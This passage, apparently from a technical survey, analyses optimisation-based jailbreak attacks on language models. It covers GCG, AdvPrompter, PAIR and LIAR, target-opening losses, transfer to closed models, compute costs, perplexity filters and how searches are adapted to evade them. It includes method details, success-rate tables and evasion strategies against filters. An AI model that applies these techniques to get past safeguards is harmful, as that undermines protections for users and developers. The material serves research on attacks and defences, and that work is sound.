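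A suffix can do more than produce the opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied a compliant opening themselves, so the suffix no longer had to produce one, and again blocked its path to the markers. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. Attacks that supplied the opening also worked better with a searched suffix than with a row of exclamation marks. The suffixes were therefore raising r as well as p, although the search had never measured r. These results come from one search method and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not apply to fluent strings or much larger models.

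### Openings without answers

A model can also begin with the target and then give nothing useful. The arithmetic model might write "Sure, 17 + 25 is" and then stop, continue with "a sum I can't work out for you", or change the subject. In each case the loss is close to zero, but the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

Zhu and colleagues found that this is common. They ran Zou and colleagues' search with the standard "Sure, here is" target on four open models and 50 harmful requests. In the main comparison, with 20-token suffixes, Llama 2 refused outright in 72.3% of cases. Gemma 2 refused outright in only 4.0%, but 17.0% of its responses were incomplete and 67.8% were off topic, unrealistic or otherwise not a real answer. The success rates were nearly the same, at 13.0% for Llama 2 and 11.2% for Gemma 2.

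Better optimisation would not have helped much. The researchers labelled 800 responses by hand and grouped them by the loss the search had reached. Lower losses produced fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and useless answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. They then supplied the standard opening directly, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher.

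Their explanation is that developers of newer models may have trained them to avoid the standard opening, or to recover after it. If so, the training didn't extend far beyond that opening. *AdvPrefix* replaces the fixed target with openings chosen separately for each model and request. A good opening leads to a full answer when someone supplies it, which makes r high, and is already fairly likely before the search begins, so p starts higher. Llama 3, for example, tends to begin with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Just dropping "Sure" from the target led to lower losses and more successes.

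The paper's headline result is that the new openings raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 14.1% to 79.5%, but this version of the attack searches over the entire prompt and doesn't keep the request x. When the request stayed in place and the search covered only a suffix, the new openings raised success from 12.8% to 54.6% with 20 tokens and from 16.4% to 69.7% with 40. A poor target can also limit how much a longer suffix helps. With the standard opening, doubling the suffix length added less than 4 percentage points on Llama 3 and took away nearly 2 on Gemma 2, while with the new openings it added 15 and 9 respectively.

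Xu, Li and colleagues keep a fixed opening and change the loss. Their first version adds a penalty when a refusal is likely to follow the opening. Once the opening appears, a second version penalises the model's current harmless continuation, which pushes the search towards a different continuation. Both extra terms are attempts to include some information about r in the score.

Despite these failures, the plain target loss carries some information. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, attacked versions of two Llama models that can produce output from an intermediate layer without running the rest. On the Llama 3 version, the final loss was three times lower for the full model than for the earliest exit, and success on one benchmark was 28% compared with 4%. On the Llama 2 version, the losses were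 closer together, and so were the success rates, at 44% and 36%. The comparison is small, with only four exits per model, but it is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result if lowering the loss matters most while it is still high, because this gets rid of outright refusals, and success then depends on what follows the opening.

### Searching when the inputs are tokens

A low loss means that a string is promising, but it doesn't show the attacker which string to try next. The attacker can't simply follow the gradient, as with an image, because words are discrete and there is no word halfway between "please" and "now".

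An attacker can still move through the space one token at a time. In the earlier example of nine two-token strings, without the perplexity limit, the attacker can use the probability of compliance as the score. The attacker starts from "please please", which works 4% of the time, and always moves to the highest-scoring string that differs by one token. The path goes through "please zib" (55%) and "zib zib" (64%) to "zib now" (83%), the best of the nine.

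With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, each string has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 such neighbours. That is tiny compared with 10⁹⁰ but still too many to test at every step. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to make a shortlist. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, replacing token u there with token v should change the loss by about:

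g · (eᵥ − eᵤ)

where eᵤ and eᵥ are the two embeddings and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. One backward pass through the model gives g for every position, and the estimates for all 640,000 substitutions then need only simple arithmetic.

The estimates are unreliable because they treat the loss as linear, while a substitution jumps to a distant point. GCG therefore takes a random sample of the most promising substitutions, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best. Suppose the current loss is 4.93 and the gradient estimates are that "zib" will lower it by 2.0 and "now" by 1.5. When the attacker runs the model, the loss is 4.60 with "zib" and 3.40 with "now", so the attacker keeps "now" and repeats the process from there. Xu, Li and colleagues observe that ranking by gradient can put a long jump in a poor direction ahead of a shorter one in a good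 direction, and their method ranks by direction first.

GCG is very close to an earlier method, AutoPrompt, but it compares substitutions at all positions, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and considers substitutions only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna produce an exact target string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. Two methods that treat tokens as continuous quantities during the search and convert them back afterwards never succeeded. GCG has also worked on newer open models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model.

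To find a universal string, GCG adds up the gradients and losses for several requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the string succeeds on all the current ones. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, warn that a search guided by the total or average loss can keep lowering the loss on requests it has already jailbroken while neglecting harder ones. Suppose two requests have losses of 0.5 and 4. Lowering the first to 0.1 improves the average as much as lowering the second to 3.6, but both changes may fail to produce a new success.

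Xiao and colleagues also questioned whether one long search is the best use of a fixed number of steps. GCG keeps a single string at each step and discards the others, including some that might have led to better strings. Their method runs several short searches, continues the most promising and then picks a final string. It compares strings by their average loss, their loss on the hardest requests, and the number of requests whose loss is already low. They searched on Llama 2 with 20 harmful behaviours and tested the resulting strings on 200. With the usual 500 steps in total, success rose from 43.7% to 78.7% on Llama 2, and from 52.5% to 69.7% on average across seven models not used in the search.

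Breadth explains only part of this gain. When Xiao and colleagues ran the short searches but chose the final string by average loss alone, the average over the seven other models was 57.0%. When they used their full set of measures to choose the final string, but not to decide which searches to continue, the average rose to 66.6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing a better string from those already found. AI agents can now design search algorithms of this kind, and the algorithms they designed in *Claudini* (2026) beat more than 30 earlier methods, mostly by recombining parts of them.

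### Searches without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still search if they can score each candidate. In random search, the attacker replaces tokens at random and keeps any change that lowers the loss. This requires only the probabilities the model assigns to the target, which some services return with their text. The substitutions are worse than GCG's because no gradient guides them, but random search avoids the computation of a backward pass.

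Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts. In each round it scores them, discards all but the best, then combines parts of those and makes some random changes. AutoDAN, for example, starts from meaningful text and changes it in ways that leave it readable.

A third approach uses another language model as the attacker. In PAIR, the attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's response and revises the prompt until the attack succeeds. TAP, a related method, explores several revisions at once and drops unpromising ones before sending them to the target. Both need only the text of the target's responses, so they work on closed systems. They usually rewrite the request as well as adding to it, so many of their prompts fall outside the formal model. Their success also depends on the attacking model's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more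 than 500 pairs of attackers and targets and found that stronger models were better attackers, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

The last approach avoids running a new search for every request. Paulus and colleagues trained a language model, AdvPrompter, to read a request and write a suffix for it. Training alternates between searching for suffixes that have a low loss on a set of training requests and teaching AdvPrompter to produce suffixes like them. The loss includes a penalty for text that doesn't read naturally. Training requires the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a suffix for a new request in one or two seconds, while the earlier methods that Paulus and colleagues tested took between 20 minutes and several hours.

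Xu, Li and colleagues list success rates for all of these approaches except random search on three older open models:

| Method | What the attacker needs | Main cost | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights, to compute gradients | Many passes through the model for each new string | 98% | 54% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | A score for each candidate | Scoring a whole population in every round | 100% | 26% | 96% |
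| PAIR | Text responses and an attacking model | Full responses from several models at each attempt | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| AdvPrompter | Token probabilities during training | Training, then 1–2 seconds for each string | 64% | 24% | 74% |

The AdvPrompter figures come from its own paper, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others. The first three methods' results differ little on Vicuna and Mistral because both models are so easy to attack. On Llama 2, the method with the most information about the model did best, but those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues measured 13.0% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model, using different requests and a judge that rejected incomplete and useless answers.

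### Strings that work on other models

All of these searches are more useful to an attacker if the strings transfer from an open model, where gradients are available, to a closed one. Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred much better to OpenAI's models than to Claude. The researchers suggest one possible reason: Vicuna, one of the models they searched on, was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small neural network to generate suffixes similar to 1,686 of those that Ben-Tov and colleagues had published. They wanted the new suffixes to transfer to other models. The published suffixes had been found on small models from three families, Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1, and none of those models was among the targets. The generator does not take the request as input. For each of 100 test requests, the researchers generated 100 suffixes and counted the request as a success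 if any of them worked.

The attack succeeded on 96% of the requests with Llama 2, 100% with Vicuna and Mistral, 99% with GPT-3.5, and 45% with GPT-4o. AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier generator, also had 100 attempts per request. It reached 1% on GPT-4o when it learned from one source model and 22% when it learned from several. Variety among the source models therefore seems to matter for transfer, although the two generators differ in other ways. All these targets are well behind current commercial models.

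The 96% success rate depends heavily on having a hundred attempts. With a single suffix per request, success on Llama 2 was only 5%. Rajput and Subramanyam report 22% for GCG on that model, but this isn't directly comparable with the 96% because GCG didn't have a hundred suffixes to try. The speed comparison is also incomplete. Their generator took 0.041 seconds per request, compared with 3.46 for AmpleGCG-Plus and 367 for GCG, but those times cover only producing the suffixes. The attacker still has to send up to a hundred prompts and check the responses, and somebody had to run GCG many times to create the training data.

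Rajput and Subramanyam also offer a mathematical reason why a generator should work about as well as the strings it learned from. Let P be the distribution of the training suffixes and Q the distribution of the generated ones. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all strings, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With R(a) again standing for a string's success rate across requests:

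|average R under Q − average R under P| ≤ total variation distance between P and Q

If the distance is 0.1 and the training suffixes work on 30% of requests on average, the generated ones must work on 20% to 40%. The inequality is correct, but it is of little use for a generator that produces anything new. P assigns probability only to the 1,686 training suffixes. If 90% of the generator's output consists of other strings, the distance is at least 0.9, and the bound allows almost any success rate. Rajput and Subramanyam present the result as an intuition, and their evidence that the generator works is experimental.

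Transfer also varies greatly between targets. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, breadth-first search raised success on GPT-3.5 from 43.3% to 80.5%, but on an early Gemma model only from 5.8% to 7.2%. An average over several targets can hide a model on which the strings almost never work.

### Success and computing power

An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how much computation the attack used. Running time is a poor measure of this because it depends on the hardware, so researchers count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Boreiko and colleagues estimate that a model with d parameters uses about 2 × k × d FLOPs to process k tokens, and another 4 × k × d for a backward pass. They count the FLOPs of every model the attack uses, including any attacking model or judge.

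For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt and target totaling 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.4 trillion operations and a backward pass takes 2.8 trillion. If each step of a GCG-style search checks the true loss of 500 candidates, those checks take 700 trillion operations, so almost all of the computation goes into them rather than the gradient. If a rewriting attack uses an attacker, a target and a judge of the same size, and each processes 1,000 tokens per attempt, one attempt takes 42 trillion operations. The rewriting attack can therefore make about 17 attempts with the computation used by a single GCG step.

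Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared attacks in this way on several model families and sizes. They put four kinds of attack on one scale of FLOPs: gradient-based optimisation, rewriting by a language model, selection from many samples, and genetic search. To each they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A simple curve of this type is:

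success = S × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the compute spent, S the ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. With S = 0.8, the first C₀ of compute brings success to 51%, the second adds 19 percentage points and the third adds 7.

Rewriting attacks tended to give the most success for a given amount of compute. Part of the reason may be that each attempt takes little compute, as in the example above. But Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran also found that the rewriting attack's steps made better progress than the optimisation attack's when both started from the same prompt. A language model can change a whole sentence in one step, while GCG changes one token.

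An efficient attack can still have a low maximum success rate, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on Llama 2, where GCG reached 54% and PAIR 10%. A rewriting attack may get its successes early and then stop improving, while a slower search continues to improve. Which one is better depends on the attacker's budget and the target, so a single success rate isn't enough to compare them.

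*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also plots success against accumulated FLOPs and summarizes each curve with a few numbers. One is the compute an attack needs on average to reach a 50% success rate, which developers can use to measure how much harder a model has become to attack. Another is the average success rate over the whole range of compute, which is high for attacks that do well even with little compute.

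Neither approach handles reuse well. Boreiko and colleagues note that an attacker who copies a working string from a public list uses no compute to find it, however long the original search took. They argue that developers are likely to patch such strings, so they won't stay useful for long. A trained generator is harder to account for, because training it takes a lot of compute but producing each new string afterward takes almost none.

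The compute needed also depends on what the attacker asks for. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content, so a benchmark with many misinformation requests will make a model look easier to jailbreak than a benchmark with few.

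## The low-perplexity condition

GCG searches only for a string that lowers the target loss, so its suffixes are usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. In 2023, researchers pointed out that a developer could catch such strings without knowing anything about jailbreaks, by checking whether a prompt looks like ordinary text. The condition perplexity(a) ≤ τ adds this check to the attacker's problem.

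### Computing perplexity

If a has k tokens and follows the request x, its perplexity is:

perplexity(a) = exp(−[log p(a₁ | x) + … + log p(aₖ | x, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)] / k)

The formula averages the negative log-probabilities of the tokens and then exponentiates the result. If each of four tokens has probability 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each position. If each has probability 1/10,000, the perplexity is 10,000.

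Because perplexity is an average, a short, unlikely string can be hidden in a long prompt. Suppose those four very unlikely tokens, with probability 1/10,000 each, appear among 36 ordinary ones with probability 1/10 each. The average negative base-10 logarithm of the token probabilities is (36 × 1 + 4 × 4)/40 = 1.3. The prompt's perplexity is therefore 10^1.3, or about 20, only twice that of the ordinary text alone.

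Many filters therefore also score short windows of the prompt. A ten-token window that contains all four unlikely tokens has a perplexity of about 158, and a four-token window that contains only those four has a perplexity of 10,000. But a harmless rare token also raises perplexity more in a shorter window. A surname with probability one in a million, surrounded by ordinary tokens, gives a ten-token window a perplexity of 32 and a four-token window a perplexity of 178.

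The prompt doesn't mark where the request ends and the added string begins, so a filter can't compute perplexity(a) directly. It has to score the whole prompt, or windows of it, which works only if the added string stands out.

### The first filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to produce 1,407 adversarial prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some of these had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. Very short prompts tended to score high, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

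A GCG suffix makes a prompt longer, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores were only a few words long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. In their test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, because these read like normal text.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) sets the perplexity limit at the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests with nothing added. On five small open models, a filter on the whole prompt caught at least 99% of GCG's prompts, and a filter on ten-token windows caught all of them.

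The researchers then gave the attacker knowledge of the filter. The new search minimised (1 − α) × target loss + α × log-perplexity, where α sets how much fluency matters. With α at 0.1, almost every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With larger values, the attack soon worked less often than sending the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, raising the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

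Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of the time could not easily satisfy both goals. They contrasted this with images, where an optimiser would normally get past such a defence quickly. Their finding was about GCG, and later methods such as AdvPrompter do produce fluent suffixes that work. The windowed version of the filter also flagged an average of 9% of prompts in a set of normal instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered untenable if the system dropped those prompts. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

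Perplexity filters are still available in software. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents one that scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately. Its default limit is 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. NVIDIA reports that the filter catches 49 of those 50, but any limit chosen this way would do the same, so the result is no evidence of how well the filter catches new attacks. NVIDIA also reports a false alarm rate of 0.04% on its own set of harmless prompts, and warns of significantly more false alarms on code and languages other than English.

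### Three ways to write the condition

A hard limit on perplexity matches what a perplexity filter does. Like any yes-or-no condition, it doesn't guide a search toward candidates that meet it, but the search can enforce it by discarding every candidate above the limit.

Adding a penalty for unlikely text to the loss guides the search toward more likely text. Jain and colleagues weight this penalty by α, and Paulus and colleagues by λ. But the attacker has to tune this weight to match a particular perplexity limit.

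The remaining form applies to an attacker who draws strings at random from a distribution ρ(a | x), for example by having a language model write them. Let ρ₀(a | x) be the distribution of an ordinary language model, the reference, and let R(x, a) be a reward for strings that work, such as the negative of the target loss. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, have the attacker choose ρ to maximise:

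average of R(x, a) under ρ − β × KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀)

KL is the divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with their base versions, and the constant β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Developers use the same objective in reinforcement learning, with a reward for good responses in place of R, to make a model safer without changing it too much.

This problem has an exact solution. Write out the divergence and collect everything into one sum over strings:

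objective = −β × Σ ρ(a | x) × log[ρ(a | x) / (ρ₀(a | x) × exp(R(x, a)/β))]

The bottom of the fraction would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Call its total Z and define:

ρ*(a | x) = ρ₀(a | x) × exp(R(x, a)/β) / Z

Substituting ρ* into the sum gives:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(ρ ‖ ρ*)

The first term doesn't depend on ρ. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is ρ = ρ*. To get ρ*, the attacker multiplies the reference model's probability for each string by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

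Suppose there are only two strings. The reference model writes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. With β = 0.5, the second weight becomes 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, and the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. A very large β would leave the probabilities close to 0.9 and 0.1, and a β near zero would put almost all the probability on the second string.

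The KL form contains the penalty as a special case. If the attacker always uses the same string a, the divergence is −log ρ₀(a | x), which is the penalty that Paulus and colleagues use, with β in place of λ. Like the penalty, the KL form sets no maximum perplexity for any single string. An odd string can still dominate if its reward is high enough to offset its low probability. A string that is 10⁴⁰ times less likely than another under the reference model needs a reward about 92 × β higher to match it.

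### LIAR

Calculating ρ* exactly would require Z, a sum over every possible string, so Beetham and colleagues' attack, LIAR, uses sampling instead. The attacker gives GPT-2 the request and samples a continuation of up to 30 tokens, without further training GPT-2 or using any information about the target. The attacker repeats this N times, sends the request with each continuation to the target model, and succeeds if any response counts as a jailbreak. Drawing more samples has a similar effect to lowering β, because the best of many samples can be further from GPT-2's typical output.

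The strings stay fluent because GPT-2 generates them all. If only one GPT-2 continuation in 10,000 has some odd property, such as being gibberish, then at most 1% of batches of 100 will contain such a string, so choosing the best of a batch will rarely select it.

Beetham and colleagues compared LIAR with three other attacks on six small open models, using 104 harmful requests. The table gives their averages.

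| Method | Set-up time | Time per suffix | Success in 1 attempt | Success in 100 attempts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 86.4% | Not reported | 94,619 |
| AutoDAN | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 80.9% | Not reported | 117 |
| AdvPrompter | 22 hours | 0.128 seconds | 46.0% | 87.0% | 29 |
| LIAR | 37 seconds | 0.078 seconds | 32.7% | 79.5% | 2.1 |

A single LIAR suffix is the least likely to work, but LIAR writes suffixes so quickly that an attacker can try many. At these speeds, writing 100 for each of the 104 requests would take about 14 minutes, while writing one GCG suffix for each would take 26 hours. These times exclude the target's responses. Vicuna took 0.192 seconds to generate 32 tokens, so 10,400 responses of that length would add 33 minutes. A service that limits how often a user can send prompts would slow the attack far more.

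The average also hides a clear failure on Llama 2. An earlier version of the paper, *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), gives results for each of the six models. Within 100 attempts, LIAR succeeded on between 80% and 100% of requests for five of them, but on only 3.85% for Llama 2, where GCG reached 23.7% with a single suffix. The published version adds four larger and newer targets, and 100 attempts succeeded on 96% of requests for Llama 3.3, 59% for GPT-4.1 mini, 47% for Qwen2-VL and 37% for GPT-4.1. Fluent text from a tiny model can therefore jailbreak some fairly recent systems but often fails against others, and all of these targets are now well behind the best commercial models.

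Beetham and colleagues counted a response as a jailbreak if roughly its first 30 tokens contained no refusal phrases, so their success rates are probably too high. A response can pass this check without giving the harmful content requested. They also acknowledge that a long suffix can change what the prompt asks for, and the check would count an answer to the changed request as a jailbreak.

The perplexity of 2.1 is also hard to accept. In one test, Beetham and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 10, GPT-2 picks almost evenly from the 50 tokens it is allowed to consider. No model can predict a nearly even choice among 50 tokens much better than chance, so the text should have an average perplexity at least in the tens, whichever model scores it, but the reported value is 2.96. The exact numbers are therefore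 doubtful, but even without them it is clear that GPT-2's sentences are more ordinary than GCG's strings.

### What the safety net bound shows

Beetham and colleagues also use the KL solution to propose a measure of how well a model would resist jailbreaks. This measure, the "safety net", compares two models tuned to give unsafe responses, one starting from the original base model and the other from the safety-trained model. It is the difference between their average unsafe rewards. The smaller the difference, the more of the safety training an attacker can undo.

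Their theorem gives an upper bound. With R_u for the unsafe reward and R_s for the safety reward:

safety net ≤ max(R_u − R_s) − min(R_u − R_s)

where the maximum and minimum are over all possible responses. They interpret a higher value on the right as a sign of a safer model. But an upper bound can't support this reading. A low bound would prove that the safety net is small, while a high one is compatible with a safety net of any size below it, including zero.

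The bound is even weaker when the unsafe reward is the negative of the safety reward, as in Beetham and colleagues' experiments. R_u − R_s is then 2R_u, so the bound is twice the range of R_u. But the safety net is the difference between two averages of R_u, so for any two models it is at most the range itself.

These quantities can be far apart. Suppose the base model gives a harmful response half the time and a safe one half the time, with unsafe rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1. By the same formula, tuning the base model for the unsafe reward raises the probability of the harmful response to 73%, while safety training lowers it to 27%. Tuning the safe model for the unsafe reward cancels the safety training and returns the probability to 50%. The safety net is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, the range of the reward is 1, and the theorem's bound is 2.

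The theorem is also about retraining the target's responses, which an attacker who can only add a string to the prompt can't do, so it doesn't settle whether a suitable string exists.

Beetham and colleagues estimated the bound from prompts. They wrote ten suffixes for each request, measured how unlikely the opening "Sure" was for the target model after each, and took the difference between the highest and lowest values. Across the six models, this score tended to be higher for models that were harder to attack. Llama 2 had the highest at 253 and Falcon the lowest at 211. But Pythia, which was jailbroken on every test request within 100 attempts, scored 248, slightly more than one of the Vicuna models. The score may be a useful rough indicator because it is closely related to the target loss, but a correlation across six models with one clear exception can't confirm the theorem's interpretation.

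### A limit based on word pairs

Perplexities from different language models are hard to compare, and a neural network can't easily explain why it finds a string strange. For these reasons, Boreiko and colleagues base their limit on an N-gram model, which estimates each token's probability by counting short sequences in a large collection of text. Theirs uses pairs of tokens, known as bigrams. In its simplest form, the model works like this:

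p(next token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

If "seventeen" occurs 1,000 times in the collection and "plus" follows it 20 times, the probability of "plus" after "seventeen" is 0.02. Anyone can look up which word pair made a string fail, and the score doesn't depend on which model is under attack.

Counting longer sequences would capture more grammar but would need far more data. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs and 33 trillion possible triples. Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs in about a trillion tokens of text, which is enough for a typical pair to appear many times but too little for every triple to appear even once.

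They score a prompt in windows of eight tokens and set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of the real text used to set it would pass. This limit is generous because a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens would give every string a perplexity of 32,000. A window therefore fails only if its token pairs are, on average, less likely than they would be under that model. A window can pass even with an extremely rare pair if the others are more common. For example, if seven of the eight tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the eighth can have a probability as low as 1 in 460 million.

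Even this limit cut the success rate of GCG in its usual form to about zero, because its strings are so strange. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to discard candidates above the limit during the search, and compared them all under the same conditions. Success rates on safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but the attacks still worked.

GCG and random search, two token-level attacks with no built-in preference for readable text, performed best. They beat attacks designed to be fluent, including PAIR. This was surprising because a fluency condition might be expected to favour attacks that are already fluent.

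The earlier example of nine strings suggests why a perplexity limit doesn't have to favor fluent attacks. The most fluent string, "now please", worked only 7% of the time, while "now now", which was less fluent but still within the limit, worked 21% of the time. Fluent attacks gain nothing by staying well inside the limit, whereas token-level attacks adapted to it can use everything it allows. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks relied on pairs of adjacent tokens that are rare in real text or absent from it, some of them typical of computer code or Reddit posts. Token-level attacks may not keep their lead over fluent attacks like PAIR, which improve when a stronger model writes the prompts.

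Checking the limit adds almost no computation, because a bigram model only looks up one number in a table for each token. In the earlier example of a GCG step with 500 candidates, suffixes of 20 tokens would need about 10,000 lookups, which is negligible next to the computation needed for the losses. The limit can still increase the total computation for an attack, because the search has fewer strings to choose from and may need more steps to find a good one.

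### Is perplexity the right measure of stealth?

A string's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that papers on attacks typically use the target model, while papers on defences more often use a separate one. NVIDIA's filter, for instance, uses GPT-2 Large, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*. A low perplexity under one model therefore doesn't show that the string would pass a filter based on another. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the windowed filter flagged 16% of ordinary instructions when Guanaco computed the perplexity and 2.5% when ChatGLM did, although each model had its own perplexity limit.

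Differences in vocabulary alone can change perplexity. Suppose a rare word has probability 1/10,000. If one model treats it as a single token, its perplexity is 10,000. If another splits it into four tokens with probability 1/10 each, the word is equally unlikely, but its perplexity is 10.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how noticeable a change is to a reader. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Very unnatural text can also score low if it is repetitive. Alon and Kamfonas found that harmful requests followed by 20 exclamation marks had perplexities below 18, because after the first few marks GPT-2 assigns a high probability to more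 of them.

False alarms are unavoidable because ordinary users send so many kinds of text. A program, a web address or a question in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data can all score as high as gibberish. Even a low false-alarm rate matters on a large service. Among a million harmless prompts, a rate of 0.04% would produce 400 false alarms, and Jain and colleagues' average of 9% would produce about 90,000. These false alarms mostly affect particular groups of users, such as programmers and people who write in less common languages.

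Raising the perplexity limit to avoid blocking these users makes it easier for fluent attacks to get through, and some of them hardly raise perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested an attack called BEAST on 21 examples and found that it increased the average perplexity in 9 of them and the maximum in only 2. Perplexity varied so much between the examples that any limit would have misclassified many prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a prompt injection attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produced readable text.

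Some newer detectors keep the token probabilities but use them differently. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging each token together with its neighbours, so that a cluster of unlikely tokens counts for more than an isolated one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it reads it. Their detector learns what is normal from the system prompt and then keeps a running total as it reads the user's text:

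new total = max(0, old total + z − c)

Here z is how far the entropy is above normal, in standard deviations, and c is a small allowance. With c = 0.5, a single token with z = 3 raises the total to 2.5, and two tokens with z = −1 bring it back to zero. Ten tokens in a row with z = 1.5 raise it to 10. If the alarm is set at 5, only the sustained rise triggers it. This method can detect fluent suffixes that a whole-prompt score misses, if the search has left a sustained rise in entropy.

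Perplexity measures don't account for what the text means, which is why handwritten jailbreaks got past Alon and Kamfonas's classifier. "Please forget the rule about arithmetic and just tell me the sum" is fluent, but anyone who read it would know what the user wanted. A low-perplexity string is hard to catch with a filter that looks for strange text, but a person or a classifier that checks for intent may spot it at once.

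Jain and colleagues question whether stealth should be part of the problem. Limiting changes to an image made sense because a person might look at it, but people don't normally check what users type into a chatbot, so an attacker has little reason to make a string look natural. They propose limiting the attacker's computing power instead. Boreiko and colleagues reply in effect that attackers have to get past perplexity filters, so they keep the perplexity limit and count the computation as well. On that view, τ represents a filter's setting rather than a human reader's suspicion, and its value depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept.

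## Judging whether a response complies

A program can quickly compute a string's perplexity, but researchers can only estimate D(x, y) with a judge. Every published success rate therefore includes that judge's mistakes.

### Refusing and being useful

Some judges measure whether the response refuses. Others measure whether it gives the requester anything useful. All four combinations are possible, as the arithmetic model shows:

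| | Not useful to the requester | Useful to the requester |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | "I'm sorry, I can't help with arithmetic." | "I can't do sums, though many people would put this one at 42." |
| **Doesn't refuse** | "Sure! Numbers are wonderful things." | "Sure, 17 + 25 is 42." |

A judge that checks only for refusal counts the chatter about numbers as a jailbreak and misses the 42 that follows an apology.

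Empty answers are common partly because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* tested this with 37 jailbreaks. The researchers first applied them to forbidden requests sent to Dolphin, a model trained to answer anything, so that only the quality of the answers could vary. They then applied the same jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

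### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches only the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. The method takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it counts gibberish and evasions as successes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that a refusal-phrase judge wrongly counted 23% of the failures as successes in a test on 100 responses, about half of them jailbreaks.

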